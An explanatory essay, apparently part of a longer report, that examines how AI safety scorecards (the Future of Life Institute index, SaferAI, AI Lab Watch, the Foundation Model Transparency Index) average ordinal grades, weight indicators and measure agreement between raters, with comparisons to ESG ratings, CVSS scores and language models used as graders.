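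This removes one arbitrary choice, since nobody has to say that a death is worth 50 injuries, but the problem of Alder and Birch partly remains. Vei and colleagues compare AIH with an older measure, the Criticality Index, which averages ranks, and note that the two are linear transformations of each other when they use the same rankings. An average of ranks treats every step between adjacent ranks as equal. Two harms whose distributions cross could therefore swap places if some steps mattered more than others, and a test that shuffles the order of the levels or adds noise might not reveal this.

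### Eighteen minutes to midnight

A number can also have a unit that nobody has defined, such as the minutes on the *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a Swiss business school. The clock is meant to show how close the world is to a point at which AI systems outside human control could do significant harm. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024, and IMD (2024) moved it three minutes closer three months later. A four-minute move in September 2025 took it to 20, and IMD (2025) noted that it had advanced nine minutes in a year. In March 2026 IMD (2026) set it at 18, citing the spread of AI agents and the military use of AI, among other things, and it was still at 18 in September 2026.

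IMD tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, adds expert opinion, and considers how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they act, how far they can affect the physical world and how well regulation is keeping up. It doesn't explain how it converts these inputs into minutes on its clock. The clock moved four minutes in September 2025 and two in March 2026, but readers can't check whether the danger grew twice as much in the first period as in the second.

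A clock reading still tempts readers to do arithmetic. IMD's clock moved eleven minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months, or about one minute every seven weeks, and at that rate it would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028. The calculation is correct, but the resulting date is meaningless. IMD calls the original reading "symbolic" and says that it wants to highlight trends and prompt discussion, not to make definitive predictions. Readers can reasonably take each move toward midnight as IMD's opinion that the danger has grown, and the accompanying articles give its reasons, but the number of minutes adds little.

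IMD contrasts its own work with experts' probabilities of catastrophe, which it calls speculative opinions based only on subjective assessments. Those probabilities have many problems, but they at least have a defined scale.

### When equal steps do little harm

Stevens conceded that people often learn something from averaging ordered labels. Bond and Lang write in their 2016 draft that they have been told several times that coding three answers as 0, 1 and 2 almost always gives essentially the same result as models designed for ordered data. This doesn't surprise them, because where one group stochastically dominates another over the labels, the standard ordered model and the simple average must agree on which group is ahead. But they argue that this agreement doesn't prove either method right, because the standard model assumes that groups differ only in their average and not in their spread.

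A reader can work out how uneven a scorecard's steps would have to be to change the order. Alder leads Birch by 20 points at D and 60 at C, for a total of 80, and trails by 20 at B and 40 at A, for a total of 60. Since 80 ÷ 60 is about 1.33, the order can flip once the largest step is more than a third bigger than the smallest, and few people would trust a grading scale to be that regular. A third company, Cedar, has an A, three Bs and a D, which averages 2.8 with the usual points. It leads Birch by a total of 100 and trails by 20, so one step would have to be more than five times as big as another to put Birch ahead. Someone could argue for steps that uneven, but would have to give a reason.

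Treating the steps between grades as equal is a fair approximation when the gap between two companies is large and one leads at nearly every grade. Having many categories also helps if the uneven steps are spread along the scale rather than bunched at one end, because the errors then tend to cancel. The approximation is poor when one company is consistent and the other is excellent in some areas and negligent in others.

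Multiplied scores need more favourable conditions, such as likelihood and severity rising together. Cox regards matrices as very useful in that case, according to the publisher Wolters Kluwer. The worst hazards then gather in one corner of the grid and the trivial ones in the opposite corner, so almost any numbers on the axes will separate them. Putting actual quantities behind the labels also helps. Vatanpour and colleagues point to drinking-water safety plans in Alberta, Canada, which assign numbers to frequency and consequence, then calculate the risk from them to place each hazard on the grid. This probably avoids rankings that are worse than chance, but its accuracy depends on the numbers assigned.

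Matrices can also be useful when nobody relies on the scores. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building one can get an organisation's leaders talking about what might go wrong and how prepared they are, so long as the matrix informs the decision without determining it. They add that users may find it hard to stay sceptical of the matrix if they see it as a simple tool.

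## How far do rankings depend on what is counted and how it is averaged?

Two graders could agree on a number for every label and still rank the same companies differently, because building a composite index involves several more decisions. Its makers first choose a scope, such as everything a company does about safety or only what it discloses. Within that scope they pick indicators, the individual items to assess. They normalise the indicators, putting them on one scale so that a benchmark result and a whistleblowing policy can be combined. Then they set weights and choose a rule for combining the weighted scores.

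Economic statisticians also have to decide what to count and how to average it, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to making these decisions. The OECD considers composite indices easier to interpret than a long list of separate indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't see how the figures were produced.

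The number of indicators on each topic acts as a weight, which is easy to overlook. The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point for each of 100 indicators. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 12 indicators on how a company acquires its training data and 3 on accountability, such as whistleblower protection, so data acquisition counts four times as much as accountability.

### Two means and a minimum

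With equal weights, the three most common ways to combine scores x₁ to xₙ are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

geometric mean = the nth root of (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)

minimum = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ

The rules differ in how far strength in one area can offset failure in another. With an arithmetic mean, a point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else. With a geometric mean, a company that halves its score in one area has to double its score in another to make up for it. With a minimum, the overall score is the company's worst score, so strength in other areas can't offset it.

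Anthropic's July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute show how the averaging method changes the effect of an improvement. Its weakest domain is existential safety, with a D+ (1.3), and its strongest is information sharing, with a B+ (3.3). Adding a full point to either grade would raise the company's arithmetic mean by 0.17. The same point would raise its geometric mean by 0.24 if added to existential safety and by 0.11 if added to information sharing. If the overall score were the lowest domain grade, a point on existential safety would raise it by a full point, and a point on information sharing would leave it unchanged.

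The institute uses arithmetic means throughout. The table below applies all three rules to the letter grades it published for each domain. The last column is the arithmetic mean without the current harms domain.

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 (D+) | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 (D+) | 2.12 |
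| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 (D) | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 (F) | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 (F) | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 (F) | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 (F) | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 (F) | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 (F) | 0.14 |

The order of the top four is very stable. Anthropic's letter is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. No weights and none of these rules can reverse that order, although they can produce ties. (The averages behind the letters could still put OpenAI first in an index that counted little besides risk assessment.)

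The six zeros are mostly an artefact of counting an F as 0, because a geometric mean needs a scale with a true zero and letter grades don't have one. All six companies have an F in existential safety, so their geometric means are zero whatever their other grades. If an F counted as 1 and every other grade also moved up a point, the arithmetic means would all rise by one and keep their order, but the six geometric means would no longer tie, ranging from 1.96 for Meta to 1.09 for Mistral.

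A geometric mean also magnifies small differences that the published letters don't show. Because the institute rounds down, a company can get an F even when a few reviewers gave it a passing grade. If four reviewers failed Meta on existential safety and a fifth gave it a D, its average would be 0.2 and its published letter would still be an F. That D would raise Meta's overall arithmetic mean by 0.03 and its overall geometric mean from 0 to 0.90.

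Zero is more meaningful on SaferAI's percentage scale, where it means that the company's framework doesn't mention a criterion. The ranking here depends on how the scores are combined. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 26, 21, 41 and 49% on SaferAI's four dimensions and OpenAI 32, 28, 38 and 35%. The arithmetic mean puts Anthropic ahead by 34.25 to 33.25. The geometric mean puts OpenAI ahead by 33.0 to 32.4, and so does the minimum, by 28 to 21, because OpenAI's scores are more even. The paper's appendix gives OpenAI a lower score for risk analysis, and using that score would put Anthropic first on the geometric mean too.

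### Which rule suits safety?

Whether to average a company's scores or take the lowest one depends on how failures in different areas combine. Suppose a company has three safeguards that fail independently, with chances of 1%, 1% and 20%, and any one failure leads to disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21.6%. Perfecting both strong safeguards would only lower it to 20%, while halving the weak one's failure rate would lower it to about 11.8%. In a case like this, an average is badly misleading and the lowest score is a fair summary.

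Now suppose the same three safeguards are layers, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. The chance of disaster is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.20, or one in 50,000, and halving any one failure rate halves it. Improving the weak layer is therefore no more urgent than improving the others, and a strong layer can make up for a weak one.

If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the filters on the company's own product no longer matter, so good filters can't make up for poor security. A filter and a team that watches for suspicious accounts are closer to layers. Stelling and colleagues also treat some measures as substitutes. On some criteria they take the higher of two scores, so a company that doesn't run robust evaluations itself can still earn full marks by commissioning them from outsiders.

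Scoring each company by its lowest grade across all domains would work badly for the Future of Life Institute's index, however. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or equal lowest, for all nine companies, so the index would reduce to that one domain, which has 4 of the 37 indicators. Two of those four concern publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers. Both are good things to do, but neglecting them doesn't lead directly to disaster.

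A minimum also depends on one score, so errors in that score don't average out against errors in others. It makes most sense for a short list of well-measured things that every company must get right. For the institute's broad domains, the average is a reasonable summary as long as readers also look at the worst grade. Anthropic's C+, for example, includes a D+ for preparing for the most dangerous systems.

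### Leaving things out

The choice of which domains to count can matter more than how their scores are averaged. In the table's last column, which leaves out the current harms domain, xAI rises from seventh to fifth, past the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. xAI failed that domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. Someone who wanted an index of catastrophic risk alone might reasonably leave the domain out.

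Changing the weights can also reorder the middle of the table, but the change has to be large. Meta scores higher than Alibaba Cloud in four domains, ties in one, and scores lower only on current harms. Alibaba Cloud would move ahead only if current harms counted for more than 39% of the total, instead of a sixth, with the other five domains weighted equally.

Recalculating an index in this way is called sensitivity analysis, and the maker of an index can do it more thoroughly than an outsider. A European Commission guide has a chapter on sensitivity analysis and includes a test that adds and removes individual indicators. The Future of Life Institute doesn't score indicators separately, so nobody can run that test on its index.

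AI Lab Watch publishes its category scores and weights, although Stein-Perlman calls both "largely judgment calls". In his July 2025 table, the weights range from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Giving all seven categories the same weight changes the top three scores from 27, 21 and 17% to about 26, 20 and 15%. The order stays the same except that xAI ties with Meta for fourth place.

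Dropping a category or changing the averaging rule affects the scores more than changing the weights does. About 85% of Meta's score of 5% comes from the category for boosting safety research, and without it Meta's total would fall below 1%, well behind xAI. OpenAI scored 0% on security and on planning, so a geometric mean would reduce its score from 17% to 0%. It would also shrink Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from six points to less than one.

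### Comparing the scorecards

Five companies appear in all three of the scorecards that cover safety. The table gives their ranks for 2025, when all three scorecards were active, with scores in brackets.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 1 (2.64) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 2 (2.10) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) | 3 (1.76) |
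| Meta | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 5 (1.06) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 4 (1.23) |

The last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition. A rank correlation summarises how similar two such orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Spearman's version is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

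The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rankings differ by one place for OpenAI, one for Meta and two for Google DeepMind. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation across the five companies is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. The correlation is also 0.7 between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, and 0.8 between the institute and AI Lab Watch.

Those figures are weak evidence because they cover only five companies. Two random orderings of five items have a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic, which is first on every list. Among the other four companies, the correlations are only 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

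The three scorecards agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs of companies. All three rank Anthropic above the other four companies, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They differ on the order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI.

Even where the scorecards agree, they aren't entirely independent. Besides SaferAI's evidence, the institute's July 2026 edition used AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research, which the institute updated and extended to more companies. Any mistakes in shared evidence will carry over to every scorecard that uses it.

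### Promises, practice and disclosure

The largest disagreement is over Meta, which SaferAI scores one point above Google DeepMind and AI Lab Watch scores 16 points below it. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on what a framework commits a company to do. Meta's framework is more explicit about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They conclude that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other".

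In AI Lab Watch's table, Google DeepMind leads Meta in all seven categories, so no change in the category weights could put Meta ahead. About 46% of the gap comes from risk assessment, which covers whether companies actually test for dangerous capabilities, and another 24% comes from safety research. SaferAI counts neither because it assesses only companies' safety frameworks. At least 70% of the gap therefore comes from things outside SaferAI's scope.

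SaferAI's one-point gap in Meta's favor is more fragile. Google DeepMind scored 27% to Meta's 20% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, but scored lower on the other three dimensions. If Stelling and colleagues had counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta. The two scorecards do measure "complementary" things, but that doesn't make either one's ranking of these two companies firm.

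SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, were based on every public document, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed this to frameworks because a research paper may record something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to continue. They also thought the old approach favoured large companies that publish a lot. Both reasons are good, but the change means that a company's 2024 and 2025 ratings from SaferAI do not measure the same thing.

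Ranking developers on disclosure gives yet another order. IBM, which came first in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), appears on none of the three safety scorecards. As a group, the five developers that release their models' weights outscored the eight that don't, both on the index overall and in every part of it, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still finished in the bottom half.

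Releasing weights earns a point on that index but can count against a company on AI Lab Watch, which calls for companies to protect their weights from theft even by the most capable intelligence services. A company can't do that once it has published them.

### What ESG ratings suggest

Investors have met this problem before, in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. The MIT Sloan School of Management reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ESG ratings of five prominent agencies, whereas credit-rating agencies agree almost perfectly.

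In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) sorted the 709 indicators used by six agencies into a common set of categories and split the agencies' disagreement into three parts. Scope disagreement arises when one agency counts something, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Measurement disagreement arises when two agencies assess the same thing differently, for example when one checks whether a company has a code of conduct and the other counts incidents. The rest comes from differences in weights.

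Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives in particular categories.

The ESG study's percentages don't carry over to AI, because the study covered many companies and five are too few for such a calculation. But as in that study, reweighting changes little in AI Lab Watch or at the top of the Future of Life Institute's table. Critics of a scorecard often criticize the weights first, because they are printed and obviously subjective. They would probably learn more by asking what the scorecard leaves out and how its graders judged what it includes.

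The effect of measurement is harder to isolate in AI, but one case is suggestive. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators, and in July 2026 it gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher. The comparison is imperfect because the companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

The rater effect is a real possibility for that panel too. Its reviewers know which company they are grading, and several of them grade the same company in more than one domain. Someone who admires Anthropic might be generous to it where the evidence is thin. Anthropic has the best or equal best letter grade in all six domains, which one would expect to see if it were really the best, or if reviewers' general impressions had spread across the grades. The institute could check by comparing the grades of reviewers who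 covered one domain with those of reviewers who covered several, but outsiders can't.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG ratings are noisy but still contain useful information, especially in the relationship between the scores and stock returns. They oppose making every agency use one standard, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and let companies manipulate it. The same argument favours having several AI scorecards. In a summary of the original study, Berg (2025) adds that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Credit raters can eventually check their ratings against defaults, but AI safety raters have no comparable record.

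Averaging scorecards cancels their errors when they are noisy measurements of the same quantity. But SaferAI rates companies' promises and AI Lab Watch rates their practices, so an average of the two would be hard to interpret as a measure of either.

### Changes between editions

Indexes often change their methods between editions, which makes their trends hard to interpret. The Transparency Index's average rose from 37 to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025, but the method changed each time.

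In 2023 the team gathered public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies object. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and fourteen did. The top score rose from 54 to 85. Much of the increase came from new disclosures in those reports, which supplied roughly half of the points for three developers. The change of method therefore raised scores largely by causing more disclosure, which is what the index measures, so the 2024 rise is more real than it might seem.

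The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Many of the rewritten indicators ask for more specific facts, such as a company's five largest sources of licensed data, and the newcomers included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies also didn't submit reports, so the team itself collected the information on six of the thirteen.

The addition of new companies can't explain all of the 17-point fall in the overall average between the two editions. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell, by amounts ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, with an average fall of 15.5 points. But the team had to gather the evidence for Mistral and five other companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some of Mistral's fall may be due to its not submitting a report, although Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only 5 points.

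The best evidence of a real decline comes from topics where the indicators stayed largely the same, such as computing power. In 2024 it was one of the three areas where companies disclosed the most new information, but in 2025 it was among the most opaque. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Averaging only the indicators and companies common to both editions would show how much of the 17-point drop came from changes in companies' behaviour.

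The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators mostly stable, but its lower rankings still change considerably between editions. In the December 2025 edition, five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17, so small changes could reorder them. Seven months later, Meta had moved from sixth to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. xAI's score fell by 0.52, too much to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July, so its latest score looks much worse than the previous one but slightly better than the one a year earlier.

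## Do different raters give the same scores?

DeepSeek's scores in the Future of Life Institute's index may have swung because of changes at the company or because of the people grading it. An inter-rater reliability test, in which two people score the same material separately, shows how much a score depends on the grader. Two research teams that score AI companies have published the results of such a test.

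### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high even when both raters answer at random. If two people each answer "yes" at random to nine questions in ten, on average they will both say "yes" to 81% of the questions and both say "no" to 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

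kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)², if both raters say "yes" to a share p of the items

Raters who always agree have a kappa of 1, and the two guessers have a kappa of 0 even though they agree 82% of the time. Under a common convention from Landis and Koch, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect".

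The same percentage agreement can give different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher when one answer is much more common than the other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test of language models on Brazilian university entrance exams, a human marker and a model agreed on 89.5% of 200 yes-or-no judgements, giving a kappa of 0.69. Two people scoring the 2025 Transparency Index agreed on 89.4%, but their kappa was probably nearer 0.78. One answer must have been much more common in the exam marking, because chance alone would have produced 66% agreement there, compared with about 52% for the index.

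### Two tests on AI companies

For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had two team members decide independently whether each company had met each indicator. The two disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, an average of about 11 of the 100 indicators per company. In the two earlier editions, raters disagreed on about 15% of decisions.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, ran a similar test on 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments, on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers, working separately, scored every company and disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, an average of about 7 of the 30 per company.

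| | Transparency Index | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,300 | 480 |
| Disputes | 138 | 117 |
| Observed agreement | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| Final share of "yes" | 40.7% | 53.3% |
| Chance agreement | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| Estimated kappa | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The kappas are estimates because they assume that both raters said "yes" as often as the final scores did. That is probably a little off for the Transparency Index, because companies corrected or added to their disclosures after the initial scoring, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average. The two raters probably said "yes" closer to 31% of the time, which would make kappa about 0.75. In the White House study, one rater may have been more generous than the other, but even if the same rater gave the higher score in all 117 disputes, kappa would rise only to about 0.54.

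Wang and colleagues call their 75.6% "substantial agreement", but a kappa of 0.51 is only moderate under the usual convention. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording, and two people could easily differ over whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. By contrast, the Transparency Index mostly covers specific facts, such as how much computing power a company used to train its model. Wang and colleagues also made their criteria more precise as disagreements came up, so two new raters using the finished criteria might agree more often.

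The whole team discussed each dispute and settled on a final score. OpenAI ended with 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. If the team had settled the disputes by tossing a coin, the typical error would have been √7.3 ÷ 2, or about 1.4 indicators, in one company's total and about 1.9 in the gap between two companies. Discussion is presumably more accurate than a coin toss, but gaps of one indicator are still too small to support a ranking.

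The study's main comparison is much more reliable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The gap equals ten indicators, far more than careless tie-breaking would produce.

The same exercise on the Transparency Index gives a typical error of about 1.6 points in a company's score and 2.3 points in the difference between two companies' scores. The seven companies in the middle of the table score between 26 and 46, so neighbours are only about three points apart on average. Errors of this size don't put IBM's lead in doubt.

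### Near misses

Plain kappa treats a B against a B- as just as bad as a B against an F. Weighted kappa uses a penalty that grows with the distance between the two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

In the most common version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one.

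*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of how much the weighting matters. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models after their release, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and a second rater independently rated seven of them. The two agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Their agreement was "moderate" by plain kappa (0.53) and "substantial" by weighted kappa (0.74). Ansari had chosen the weighting in advance, published both figures and warned readers about the small sample. Weighted kappa here squares the distance between ratings, which assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Averages of ordinal scores are fragile because they rely on the same assumption.

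A single agreement figure for a whole scorecard can also hide low agreement on one part of it. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues had two outside coders rate eleven alignment benchmarks on eight dimensions. The coders used definitions written beforehand and had to support every score above zero with a quotation. They agreed on 92% of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.85, but kappa was only 0.577 for the dimension on how a benchmark tests a model's handling of unclear requests. The coders had trouble telling whether a benchmark measured this deliberately or only touched on it. A SaferAI scorer might have similar trouble choosing between "partially" and "moderately".

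### The error in a panel's average

A panel publishes an average, so readers need to know how much that average would change with different reviewers. Suppose that seven reviewers give a company the following grades for governance:

B+, B, B-, B-, C+, C, C-

In grade points, these average 2.53, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.56. The standard error of the average is:

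standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of reviewers) = 0.56 ÷ √7 = 0.21

The standard error is roughly how much the average would vary across new panels of seven drawn from the same pool of experts. For a panel this small, a 95% range extends about 2.4 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.0 to 3.0, or from a C to a B. The first decimal of 2.53 is therefore uncertain, and the second is almost meaningless. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviewers, and reducing it to 0.005, where the second decimal would start to be meaningful, would take more than 12,000.

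If reviewers' errors in different domains are unrelated, averaging six domains would lower the standard error of the overall score to about 0.09. But if a harsh reviewer is harsh in every domain, the standard error would stay close to 0.21.

Comparisons between companies can be much more reliable than the scores themselves. If each of the seven reviewers graded a second company exactly one step lower, that company would average 2.19. The gap of 0.34 would have a standard error of only 0.02, because a harsh reviewer marks both companies down and the harshness cancels out. It doesn't cancel between editions when the panel changes, so a small gap between two companies in one year can be more reliable than a small change in one company's score from year to year.

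Statisticians summarise a panel's reliability with the intraclass correlation. The version for the average of k reviewers is:

intraclass correlation = C ÷ (C + (R + E) ÷ k)

C is the variance between companies (the square of the standard deviation), R is the variance from some reviewers being harsher than others, and E is the remaining disagreement. If the invented panel's spread is 0.56 and the companies' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.67 for one reviewer and 0.93 for the average of seven.

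The panel's correlation of 0.93 is high mainly because the companies are so different, and its averages still have a standard error of 0.21. If the companies' true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same reviewers, disagreeing just as much, would have a correlation of 0.67. Adding a few obviously bad companies to a scorecard therefore makes its panel look more reliable without helping anyone compare the companies at the top.

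### Agreement that nobody can check

Outsiders can't calculate any of these figures for the Future of Life Institute's scorecard because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It could publish the standard deviation of the grades for each company and domain without revealing who gave which grade.

SaferAI's reviewers checked a colleague's scores instead of scoring from scratch, so there was no second independent set to compare. People who review a score start from the number they are shown, and their agreement is weak evidence that they would have given the same score independently. Because Stelling and colleagues published their evidence and criteria, anyone with the time could rescore the frameworks and report a kappa.

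In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid describe how a global bank's innovation laboratory scored ten AI agent platforms on nine dimensions, such as memory and ease of use. The laboratory didn't keep each rater's scores, so nobody could calculate how well the raters agreed. The ranking matched the consensus the panel had reached in discussion, but Ali and colleagues point out that this wasn't an independent check, because the same people produced both.

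They could still check whether scores on the nine dimensions moved together. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when scores for the same item rise and fall in step, was 0.98. They suspect a halo effect, in which a good demonstration lifted every score, because memory and protocol support have little to do with each other. They estimate that the panel had measured about one and a half distinct things rather than nine.

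The same calculation on the Future of Life Institute's published letter grades for July 2026, converted into grade points, gives about 0.97 across its six domains. That could reflect a rater effect like the one in ESG ratings, or companies that are careful or careless in every domain. Either way, the six grades move too closely together to count as six independent pieces of evidence about a company.

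### Ten coin tosses

Security analysts have tried for much longer to make separate raters agree. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0.0 to 10.0. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is "Medium" and 7.0 to 8.9 is "High". Analysts have a manual, worked examples and an online calculator, which is more guidance than most people who rate AI risk get.

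Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four of eight security flaws. One was a case of stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs for everyone who opens the page. Only 58% said the attack requires action by a user, which is the correct answer under the official guidance because someone has to open the page. Users also split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which concerns whether damage can spread beyond the flawed component, for all five flaws where the researchers tested it.

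Different answers to those two questions alone can change the category. Suppose analysts agree on the other six answers: an attacker can exploit the flaw easily over the internet without logging in, and it does minor damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. The CVSS formula gives 5.4 ("Medium") if the attack needs a user's action and the scope stays the same, and 7.2 ("High") if it needs no user action and the scope changes. The formula gives scores to a tenth of a point, but two answers on which professionals are split can move the score by 1.8 points.

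Wunder and colleagues also had 59 of the participants rescore two of the flaws they had scored originally, nine months later. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 fell into a different severity category, 27 of them higher and 24 lower, so there was no general drift up or down. Among these participants, 68% changed at least one category. More years of experience with CVSS did not make people more accurate, but consulting the documentation did, and about 30% had never read it.

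Most participants still found CVSS useful, and consistency seems possible for organisations that score many flaws. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compares severity scores from different issuers, found little disagreement over Oracle's scores.

The study also shows that agreement statistics can have the same problems as the scales they check. For one flaw, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", which gave a coefficient of 0.75. For another, about 70% chose "network" and 30% chose "local", which gave a coefficient of 0.33. Participants were no more divided on the second flaw, but the formula treats the options as equally spaced numbers, and "local" is two places from "network" while "adjacent network" is one.

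### Language models as graders

AI already helps to gather evidence for scorecards. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for company disclosures, and Wang and colleagues used an AI search service, but people assigned the scores in both projects. Having a language model apply the criteria as well would be cheap, and its scores would be far more consistent than the security analysts' were. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a model graded the same 30 answers five times, and the average kappa between its runs was 0.983. However, a model's grades could be wrong in the same way every time and still agree perfectly.

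Agreement with human raters is a harder test, though human raters may agree only moderately with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), trained experts rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution. After several rounds of calibration, the kappas for agreement between experts were still between 0.45 and 0.64, and a model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

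*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study closer to AI safety, tested three models as judges of chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The models' kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best model alone. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

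How well a model appears to do also depends on which humans it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. In one of them, a model matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority in only 51%.

Models also err in consistent directions, and averaging several models' scores won't remove an error they share. The model marker in *BLUEX v2* erred mostly by giving credit that the humans had refused. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) notes that model judges favour longer answers and that longer answers are also more likely to touch on each criterion. A company could exploit both by publishing a longer safety framework. *BenGER* (2026) found that a model could stand in for an expert grader on German legal exam answers written by people, but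 failed the same test on answers written by models. This is a reason for caution if companies draft their safety documents with AI.

Models can agree with each other too much. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three models on 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 among the humans and 0.71 among the models. Nearly all of the difference came from three answers on a point that the regulations didn't settle. The models mostly agreed on those answers while the examiners disagreed, but the models' agreement is only weak evidence that their marks were right.

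### Shared mistakes and real disagreements

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if they read the same incomplete file. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent with their own search of six companies' disclosures. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. They put both sets of information into the file before scoring. If they had relied only on their own search, two careful scorers could have agreed that a company disclosed nothing on a topic when it had disclosed something.

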